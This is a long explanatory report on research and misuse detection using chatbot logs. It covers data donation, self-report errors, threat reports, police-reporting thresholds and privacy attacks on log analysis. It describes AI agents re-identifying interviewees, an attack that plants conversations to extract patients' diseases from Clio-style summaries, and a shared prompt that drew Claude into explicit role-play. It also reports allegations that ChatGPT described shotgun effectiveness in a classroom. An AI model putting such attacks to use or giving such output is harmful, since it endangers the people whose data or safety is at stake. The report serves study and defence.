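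Outside researchers can link chat histories to survey answers by asking users to donate their data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people obtained their ChatGPT histories using their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and gave them to the researchers. Donors also filled in a survey, in which 71% named learning and education as a main purpose.

Most people decline to donate their chat histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them shared their chats. A history can reveal a lot about its owner even with names removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this risk using 1,057 donated histories.

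The same survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of users chose companionship, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Someone can come for entertainment and still come to see a character as a friend. A researcher who asked only for the main reason would have missed most of the users who described their chatbot as a companion.

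### The 2025 study of emotional use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT by analysing logs, surveying users and running a randomised trial (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

The study used 25 classifiers to detect emotional signs in more than three million logged conversations, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name. It concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random group of voice users with heavy users, who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. A given sign appeared rarely or never in most heavy users' conversations, but a few heavy users had it in more than half of theirs.

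The survey, a pop-up with 11 questions, drew 4,076 replies, which the researchers linked to account numbers. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also tended to show more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detected something users recognised. This comparison covered only about 400 people because it required a completed survey and conversations mostly in English. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the pop-up appeared only on the website, so people who used only the phone app never saw it.

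The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice.

In logs of everyday use, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that it made conversations more emotional. The difference in the logs is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. This would have been hard to establish with a survey, since few users could say how they would have behaved in the other mode.

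The trial also had weaknesses. Three in five recruits did not complete it, and those who did may have enjoyed the chatbot more than those who dropped out. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but the trial had no group without a chatbot to compare them with. Its outcomes relied on self-report, using standard scales for measures such as emotional dependence and problematic use, according to the trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

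### How accurate self-reports are

People are poor at recalling how much they use their devices. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons of self-reported use with use logged by software, mostly for phones. The correlation was 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the differences between people in logged use. In a further set of 49 comparisons, the average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23, so no standard correction would fix the errors.

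These studies predate chatbots and cover how much people use technology, not why. They still give good reason to take frequency and timing from the log and ask people only for what the log lacks.

People also hide behaviour that might reflect badly on them. *Artificial Integrity*, a study of 81 American undergraduates, found concerning AI use among 41% to 70% of them, depending on which signals the researchers counted. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that more than half of the students who showed clear signs of AI use denied it, though some may have been telling the truth, since the signs are not proof.

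Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied workers on Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. When they asked 504 workers whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, 11.3% said yes. Among 408 other workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories, 68.4% had done so, according to those histories.

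The gap does not measure lying, partly because the two groups differed in how often they used ChatGPT. All the donors used it at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the people surveyed. But if those weekly users behaved like the donors, about 43% of the survey group should have said yes even if nobody else had ever used AI. Forgetting could explain much of what remains, since the donors averaged more than 1,700 submissions each and AI had helped with only 1% of them. The 68.4% may also be somewhat too high, because one classifier error is enough to count a worker as having used AI.

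To see whether anonymity would make people more honest, the researchers tried a list experiment on another 1,996 workers. They showed each worker lists of harmless statements and asked only how many were true. One list also contained the statement about using AI, and the amount by which it raised the average count gives the share of people for whom it is true. The result was 14.2%, too close to the direct question's 11.3% to show that anonymity made a difference. The list experiment was also less precise. Its margin of error (9.7% to 18.7%) was wider than that of the direct question (8.7% to 14.3%), even with four times as many people. It also can't count people who don't realise that they broke a rule. A researcher who used indirect questions to study cheating told Kapoor, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the results were conservative because students had to recognise when their AI use was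 not allowed.

### A worked example: medical questions at night

Suppose a provider's logs show that medical questions rose over six months from 4% to 6% of messages sent between midnight and 5 a.m. Anthropic now samples its logs finely enough to show hourly use, so a provider could notice such a change. The analyst should first check that the number of medical messages rose as well as their share, and that nobody changed the classifier.

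At least three explanations are plausible. People may be asking about symptoms that begin at night, when they cannot reach a doctor. Nurses on night shifts and students revising for exams may be using the chatbot more. Or people may be raising old worries once the rest of the household is asleep. A message such as "Is a temperature of 39.5 dangerous?" fits all three.

The question "What made you ask this now?" would separate them. The options could be a problem that began or got worse tonight, work or study, an older worry that the person now had time or privacy to ask about, something else, and "prefer not to say".

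The provider should draw a random sample of the night-time medical messages and a similar daytime sample, and put the question to the adults who sent them. If work is as common a reason at 3 p.m. as at 3 a.m., it does not explain what is different about the night-time messages. The question should appear after the answer so that it does not delay urgent advice, such as whether to call an ambulance. The provider should not ask it in conversations that mention an emergency or self-harm, even though this leaves a gap in the results.

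A single round would show why people ask at night, but it takes two rounds to show why more of them do so now. Suppose users sent 100,000 such messages in March, 30% of them for work, and 150,000 in September, 50% of them for work. Work messages rose from 30,000 to 75,000, which accounts for 45,000 of the 50,000 additional messages. The provider therefore has to start asking before it knows there will be a rise to explain.

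Non-response could still ruin the result. A parent with a feverish child will probably ignore the pop-up, while someone idly reading about cholesterol may be happy to answer. With invented response rates, a sample of 1,000 people might look like this:

| Reason for asking | People | Share who answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem that began or got worse tonight | 500 | 5% | 25 | 16% |
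| Work or study | 200 | 20% | 40 | 26% |
| Older worry | 300 | 30% | 90 | 58% |

Half of these people had an urgent problem, but the survey would give an estimate of 16%, and asking ten times as many people would give the same wrong answer. Because 845 people did not reply, the answers alone show only that between 2.5% and 87% of the people had an urgent problem.

The logs can narrow this range because they also include conversations from people who ignored the question. If those conversations mention pain or fever far more often, the analyst can give extra weight to the people who mentioned pain or fever and did answer. Sehgal and colleagues made a simpler check and found that donors who later shared their Prolific records and donors who did not used ChatGPT at about the same rate, one conversation every four days. The two groups could still have had different things to hide. The provider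 could also pick some non-responders at random and ask them again the next morning, when the fever may have passed and they still remember why they asked.

### Users with something to hide

Someone who asked about medicines in order to poison a relative would presumably tick "work or study", because they could lose their account or face a police investigation if they told the truth, and there is no penalty for lying. Admitting it in an interview would not be safe either, since Anthropic's Trust and Safety team may review an interview session that its systems flag, as it may any other conversation.

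Careless answers would also outnumber real confessions, just as false positives outnumber real cases when a classifier looks for something rare. Even if only 1% of people ticked "to hurt someone" as a joke or by mistake, almost every confession would be false. A list experiment would protect people who confessed, but its margin of error of several percentage points would be too large to detect something so rare.

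Most people who ask about medicines at night have no harmful purpose to hide, and a few false answers barely change a percentage. Asking users for their reasons is therefore a good way to explain ordinary use, but it works poorly for finding hostile users. A provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on those users' honesty, such as what they had the model do and which other accounts they control.

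## Using logs to detect misuse

Companies usually search for scammers, attackers and other hostile users in stages. Software flags a small share of conversations, investigators look for related accounts, and a person reads some of the material before they decide what to do.

### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate an affectionate message into Indonesian. Over the next week, the user asks for dozens more, addressed to different men, and several mention a fee. A classifier flags one of these conversations as possible fraud. The flag shows only that the text resembles text that people have labelled as fraud. A novelist's dialogue or a victim's question about whether a suspicious message is genuine could also trigger a flag.

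Some misuse cases start with information from outside the logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company investigates misuse, lists outside partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to an account used to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

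Investigators then check whether other accounts belong to the same operation. If ten accounts send nearly identical love letters to different men, the letters are much less likely to be a novelist's work. But a link between accounts does not show that each one was misused. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a group in Russia that used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the group, and eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

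A human reviewer can read the conversations in order and notice things that a score leaves out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which the conversations left little doubt about the users' intent. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. In isolated cases, users identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

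The reviewer may find an innocent explanation and take no action. A warning suits someone who may not have known the rules, while a ban makes more sense when the violation is serious, repeated or part of a coordinated effort. To justify a warning or a ban, the provider only needs to show that the user broke its rules. Reporting a possible attack to the police also requires a judgement about what the person will do away from the chatbot, and the log is least informative about that.

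Banning an account does not undo what its owner has already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to develop a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local computers with a different model, so the ban stopped further design work with Claude but not the surveillance.

### What Clio found in 2024

Anthropic designed Clio to describe large groups of users without exposing anyone, but also runs it to look for misuse. For these runs, Tamkin and colleagues turned off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check so that a small number of authorised staff could trace a suspicious cluster back to its accounts.

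The accounts mentioned earlier, whose requests for search-engine keywords each looked harmless alone, turned out to be an automated network that used the free version of Claude to produce spam. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of its rules against such content, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio also drew attention to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission.

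In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for kinds of misuse it hadn't anticipated. Claude picked out conversations about American politics, and staff then reviewed clusters of these conversations. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They had Claude give each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. Across clusters, the average score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

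This is good evidence that both methods flag broadly the same subjects. It is weaker evidence about individual conversations, because mistakes partly cancel out when researchers average over a cluster. The comparison also treats Claude's score as the correct answer, so it cannot reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers share.

The disagreements were more useful than the correlation because they showed Anthropic what to fix. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV or a job application. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in these documents caused this, because such details also appear when someone tries to track a target. Harmless programming questions about security or networks also caused false alarms, as did conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game whose players discuss how much damage a sword or a spell does.

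The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages are not detection rates, because some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules. Even when the classifiers missed a conversation, Claude may have refused the request.

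Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a Clio cluster, because a cluster can contain innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues treat the results as leads for further investigation. They also acknowledge that Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding one person with an extreme plan. That requires a detector that checks every conversation.

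### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a tenth of the error rate in the earlier poisoning example. The detector correctly flags 95 conversations, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct (95 out of 1,095).

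A second check can greatly improve this. In the table, whose figures are all invented, the check confirms 90% of the dangerous conversations that reach it and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

| Method | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detector at a stricter setting | 70 | 100 | 41% |
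| Detector, then an independent check | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Detector, then a check that repeats half of its false alarms | 86 | 500 | 15% |

The provider could instead make the detector stricter. At the stricter setting in the table, it wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000, but it misses 30 of the 100 dangerous ones. With these numbers, the second check is better, since it misses about 14 dangerous conversations and leaves half as many false alarms.

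The improvement depends on the second check being independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and this is hard to achieve. Two language models trained on similar text may both mistake a Dungeons & Dragons battle for a real one. A human reviewer who sees the label "high risk" before reading may be inclined to agree with it. Different evidence, such as whether the account belongs to a coordinated group, helps more than a second opinion on the same words.

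Looking at accounts instead of single conversations can make misuse easier to detect, but it can also mislead reviewers. Someone who plans an attack may return to the subject several times, which gives the detector more chances to flag it. But a Dungeons & Dragons player may set off a false alarm every weekend, and a reviewer who sees twenty flags on one account could easily conclude that the player is obsessed.

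These results also depend on how rare dangerous conversations are. If only 10 of the million conversations were dangerous, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags would be correct, and about 15% after the independent check. A provider rarely knows the true number. To estimate it, staff would have to review a random sample of unflagged conversations as well as the flagged ones. When dangerous conversations are this rare, even a large sample might contain none.

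Human review is also slow. At five minutes each, 1,095 flags would take about 91 hours to review, and a large provider handles many millions of conversations. In practice, reviewers see the highest-scoring flags first, so low-scoring ones may wait a long time.

### Who was behind it

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing operations they have shut down. Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and covert propaganda. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use the report to estimate how common misuse is.

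Many of the cases name the people or organisation that Anthropic believes responsible. Some of the evidence comes from the logs. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location, but their users repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Anthropic then found public sources that supported what they had said about their roles.

Luck also helped OpenAI investigate a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report on several sites, in posts dating from late October onwards.

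The posts are fairly strong evidence that the campaign was real, because the hashtag was obscure and they matched the user's account in timing and theme. The user also described spreading false news that a Chinese dissident had died. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023, but anyone who had read the news could have claimed credit for it. OpenAI found an account on X that fitted the description but did not attribute it to a specific operation.

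Exact matches between a model's output and published text are stronger evidence of misuse. In one Russian case, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text word for word.

Public evidence alone is sometimes enough to expose an operation. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, partly because they shared hosting. The sites had also published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic could not establish who had paid for them. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts, very likely Russian, that promoted a think tank called the International Burke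 Institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online (Constantinescu, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*), a check anyone could repeat with a search engine.

Language and working hours are weaker clues. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that generated posts against American data centres and "likely originated in China". The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which people also use in Singapore and elsewhere. In an earlier case, users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong company wrote in Simplified Chinese, although Traditional Chinese is usual there. They were mostly active during mainland office hours. Several such clues together justify calling an origin likely, but not much more.

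The companies vary their wording with their confidence in an attribution. Anthropic reported "high confidence" that two groups of accounts belonged to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies, but only "medium confidence" that a Chinese monitoring operation was run by a contractor rather than by the state itself. In a case about anti-torpedo weapons, it suspected a link to a Chinese manufacturer but could not attribute the work to a specific organisation.

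OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, relies heavily on what the operators wrote about themselves. Russian users mainly had ChatGPT write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the propaganda itself. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), these reports helped tie earlier campaigns to Russia. They are valuable because the writers presumably did not expect OpenAI to read them. But people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate their success, so the reports are better evidence of who ran a campaign than of what it achieved.

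A front organisation can also involve people who have done nothing wrong. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. If one of those employees had used a chatbot for research, their account would have looked like part of the operation, and their work would in a sense have been part of it.

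Outsiders can check the posts, websites and articles, but they cannot read the private conversations that link this material to a particular user. They have to rely on the company for that link, and the company benefits from appearing vigilant. An attribution is therefore more convincing when another organisation reaches it separately. In the Central African case, the outside investigators independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

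### What threat reports miss

The published reports probably give a distorted picture of misuse because so many of their cases depend on careless users. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, while skilled ones can make their requests look legitimate. Misuse is also harder to detect when users spread their activity over several accounts or services, and providers try to compensate by sharing their findings with one another.

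Even a complete record can consist of requests that look ordinary. One user in Russia had Claude find suppliers, write requests for quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane". The clearest sign of their purpose was in briefings to the user's director, which openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls.

Anthropic has also banned people without concluding that they meant harm. Its report describes five cases in which working scientists did biological research that could have supported weapons development. They had bypassed the company's regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their research, which justified a ban whatever that purpose was. This conduct was weak evidence that they were making weapons, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

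### Two decisions about the police

In September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a local sheriff's office. The next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and sent them to human reviewers, who alerted law enforcement. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff later said she had described using AI like a "diary".

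Court records list a felony charge against a Florida woman, filed on 30 September, under a law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The offence carries up to 15 years in prison, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). The charge is unproven, and because it concerns making a threat, even a conviction would not necessarily show that she planned to carry one out.

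Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when these reports appeared. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its guidance on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". If the messages were reported accurately, the user named a target and mentioned a weapon. A reviewer could reasonably have thought that this met both standards, but could not have known whether she was venting.

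On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, in shootings that included an attack on the secondary school. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that an investigation found the attacker had made threats on ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shootings but had not told the police at the time.

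The provincial government is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit alleges that the company's safety systems had flagged the account months earlier and that the company should have alerted law enforcement (The Yeshiva World, *OPENAI SUED*). Altman has apologised publicly, but the suit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

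In September a journalist published some of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's reported conversations with ChatGPT. In one, ChatGPT allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (The Canadian Press, 2026). The federal government said the account raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

Judging OpenAI's decision fairly would require knowing exactly what its staff had read when they banned the account. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI is contesting the order, The Canadian Press reported in October.

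The outcomes don't quite show that Anthropic made the right decision and OpenAI the wrong one. In Florida no attack took place, but nobody can tell whether the arrest prevented one. Tumbler Ridge became known because the user went on to kill people. Other users may have typed similar things and then done nothing, and their accounts never make the news. OpenAI's silence would look very different if it had seen one such account than if it had seen ten thousand.

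### How sure a provider should be

A provider has to decide how likely an attack must be before it calls the police. Let *p* be the probability that the user is dangerous, *B* the harm that a report would be expected to prevent if they are, and *C* the harm that it would do if they are not. Reporting does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which gives a threshold of:

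minimum probability = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 20 times *C*, the provider should report anyone with at least about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If *B* is only four times *C*, the threshold rises to 20%.

The argument for a low threshold is that *B* can be enormous. A wrongful report may lead to a frightening visit from the police, but a missed one may lead to eight deaths. On this view, the provider doesn't need to be sure, because its report only starts an inquiry, and the police can find out things the provider can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. A ban is not a substitute for a report, because it prevents misuse of the chatbot but doesn't keep the person away from a school. After a ban, the provider also can no longer see what the person types on that account.

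Supporters of a high threshold can reply that *B* is smaller than it looks, because it counts only the harm that a report would prevent, and the police may visit, find no grounds to act and leave. *C* is also larger than one unpleasant visit. An armed response to somebody in distress can get people hurt, and an innocent person who is arrested can lose their job. People who hear about such cases may stop confiding in chatbots, including some who would have calmed down after typing out their anger or accepted advice to seek help. Officers who receive hundreds of false reports may also take the next one less seriously.

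Applying the formula to the earlier figures shows how much the decision to report depends on the quality of the evidence. When the detector works alone, 9% of its flags are right, so a provider with a threshold of 5% would report all of them. The police would then investigate about 1,000 harmless conversations for every 95 dangerous ones. With a threshold of 20%, the provider would report none. After the independent check, 63% of the remaining flags are right, so the provider would report them at either threshold. Better review would therefore settle many cases that people now argue about as matters of principle.

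The 63% is an average, but reviewers have to judge individual cases. A named target, a date and access to a weapon should all raise the estimate, while a long history of angry messages that led to nothing should lower it. A rule that requires imminent harm reduces false reports, but it can exclude someone who describes a detailed plan months in advance. A sensible rule for such cases would give more weight to how specific and serious the plan is than to how soon the person might act.

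Providers also need to learn what happened after they made a report. If the police told them how many reports had uncovered a real danger, providers could estimate *p* from experience. They would still know little about the people they decided not to report, because they would hear about most of them again only if something went wrong.

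## Preventing analysis of logs from exposing individuals

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches for researchers, made by about 650,000 people over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number. Within days, two New York Times reporters traced one of the numbers to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. All her other searches carried the same number, including those about medical conditions, some of which she had researched for friends. A reader could have learned private facts about her and also drawn false conclusions. AOL withdrew the files, but other people had already copied them.

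Deleting the numbers as well would have helped, because nobody could then have linked her searches to each other. With a chatbot, a single message may be enough to identify someone. Suppose a man writes that he is the only vet on a small island and asks whether his antidepressant is safe with grapefruit juice. The message contains no name, address or account number, so a program that deletes names would leave it unchanged, but anyone who knows the island would know who wrote it.

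### Tracing a text to its author

Language models that can search the web have made this kind of re-identification much easier. In December 2025 Anthropic published the transcripts of its interviews with 1,250 professionals. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes a re-identification attack on the 125 scientists among them. The attack required only a model with web search and a few instructions in everyday language. The author withheld the details to protect the participants. Scientists are probably easier to identify than most people, since they tend to talk about projects they have also published under their own names.

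*AgentDoxx* (2026) found that masking names protected few of the people whom AI agents could identify from interview transcripts. Its 822 transcripts are synthetic but draw on public information about real people, so the researchers knew whom each one described. They took a sample of transcripts that agents could trace to the right person, masked the names, and let the agents try again. At least one agent still found the right person for 85.3% of the sample. The sample left out people the agents could not identify before masking, so this rate does not apply to all interviewees.

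### Inferring age, gender and country

Someone reading the logs can also learn things about a user without finding out who they are. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* tested this on ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated. About a third of the messages contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. People rarely stated their age or gender outright. The researchers removed the messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest.

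They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. For Pakistan, precision is the share of the model's "Pakistan" answers that were right, and recall is the share of Pakistani users that it recognised:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision was 0.98 and recall 0.53, so F1 was 0.69. An ordinary average would be 0.76. F1 stays closer to the lower number, so a model cannot get a high score by naming a country only in the obvious cases. For the overall scores, the researchers averaged the categories and gave larger ones more weight:

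| What the model inferred | Always choosing the largest group | A simpler statistical model | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama did much better than the alternatives on country, but barely better than the simpler model on age. On gender, it was right for about 76% of people, while calling everyone a man would have been right for 66%. For country and gender, the first 5% of the typical user's history was enough for a correct answer that did not change as the model read more.

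The score for country needs careful interpretation because many Brazilians write in Portuguese, which largely reveals their country. The filter also searched for people's descriptions of themselves, not for every place name, so some messages may still have mentioned local cities. The score therefore measures how much information about country remains after a provider deletes what users say about themselves, and a stricter filter might leave less.

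Llama associated technical questions with men and wrongly labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It associated technical skill and fluent English with American or British users, and placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country. It also associated an interest in current technology with youth, and did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

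Some people therefore lose privacy because the model guesses correctly, while others get a false profile that an advertiser or employer might act on. Wrong guesses would also distort population statistics. Women made up 34% of this group, but the precision and recall figures imply that Llama labelled only about 22% of it as female. An analyst who used the model to estimate the share of women among a chatbot's users would have underestimated it by about a third.

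### Clio's four layers of protection

Anthropic avoids many of these risks by publishing descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to exclude from these descriptions anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a 15-person business. It has four layers of protection, which the island vet's message can illustrate.

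A model first writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to omit private information. For the vet, it might write "Explain whether an antidepressant interacts with grapefruit juice", with no mention of the island. After clustering, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. Another model then describes each remaining cluster, again with instructions to leave out private details. Finally, an auditing model removes any cluster whose description still contains such details.

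In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues used an auditing model to measure how much private information remained at each stage. The model rated text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and they counted ratings of 1 and 2 as private. A message that mentions the writer's family and the town of Springfield, Ohio, gets a 3, because it could come from several thousand people. The model found private information in about 10% of raw conversations and 1.5% of the descriptions of individual conversations. It rated nearly all cluster descriptions 5 and none below 4. The sample was 5,000 conversations according to the paper's text, but 25,000 according to its list of runs.

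These results show that the layers remove most obvious identifiers but depend on a model's judgement of what is private. Tamkin and colleagues tested that judgement on 1,237 descriptions, and the auditor was right on 98%. But they made the private examples by adding invented details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions. An added address is easier to recognise than a set of three ordinary facts that together fit only one person.

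Finding no leaks in a limited sample also cannot rule out rare ones. If an auditor checks 300 descriptions and finds no leaks, as many as 1% of all descriptions could still contain one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the layers may fail together. Three of the four rely on models, which may miss the same problems.

### What happens when summaries quote users

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often summaries of conversations leak personal information without such precautions. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted "canaries" (made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings) in many of them. A program clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had a summary that revealed at least one.

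The rate is much lower per canary than per cluster. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (about 3%) appeared in a summary, because each summary quoted just a few conversations. Any one user was therefore fairly safe, even though nearly every published summary exposed someone.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and had a program delete strings that looked like identifiers. No canaries appeared after that, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The deletion program had patterns for the planted strings, which made this result easier to achieve. It would not have caught a description such as "the only vet on the island". Mehta also applied both measures at once, so the test does not show how much each contributed. Clio does not quote conversations, so these results are little evidence of how well it works. They are a good reason, though, to leave "typical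 examples" out of a report on chat logs.

### Recovering a hidden count

Even when a small group is withheld, readers can sometimes calculate its size from the published figures. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations that Claude has sorted by the user's frustration. The published figures are 70% "low" and 29% "medium", while "high" is omitted because it falls below the minimum. Every conversation is in one of the three categories, so exactly one must be "high".

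Withholding the "medium" figure too would solve this, since readers would then know only that "medium" and "high" together make up 30 conversations. But they would also lose a figure that was large enough to publish.

Anthropic does not treat a recovered count as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn something about an identifiable person. This standard is reasonable for a cluster about fixing web pages, where a reader learns only that one unknown person in 100 was very frustrated. It is less reassuring if the categories concern illness and the reader already knows who most of the 100 people are.

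### Planted conversations

A minimum group size protects a user only if the other members of the group are genuine. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker plants conversations in the data before the analysis. The tests used a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. The targets were 100 synthetic medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from the published cluster descriptions.

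The attack was most successful against a copy that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, where the attacker extracted the disease from 65% of the conversations and was almost always right. When the copy used Claude models, as the real system does, the attacker gave a confident answer for 17% of the patients, and every answer was correct. Guessing only from the facts the attacker already had would have been right for about 24% of those patients.

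Larger samples made the attack much harder. The following results are for Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one:

| WildChat conversations in the analysis | Patients whose disease the attacker extracted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The last figure is two patients out of 100, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The rate might be lower still in Anthropic's studies for outside researchers, which used about 250,000 conversations each. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few clear leaks are a serious breach, because the attacker can tell which answers are reliable.

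Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's final layer, an auditing model, on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. Across the four model families they tried, it flagged none of the descriptions and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age, gender and common symptoms were generic.

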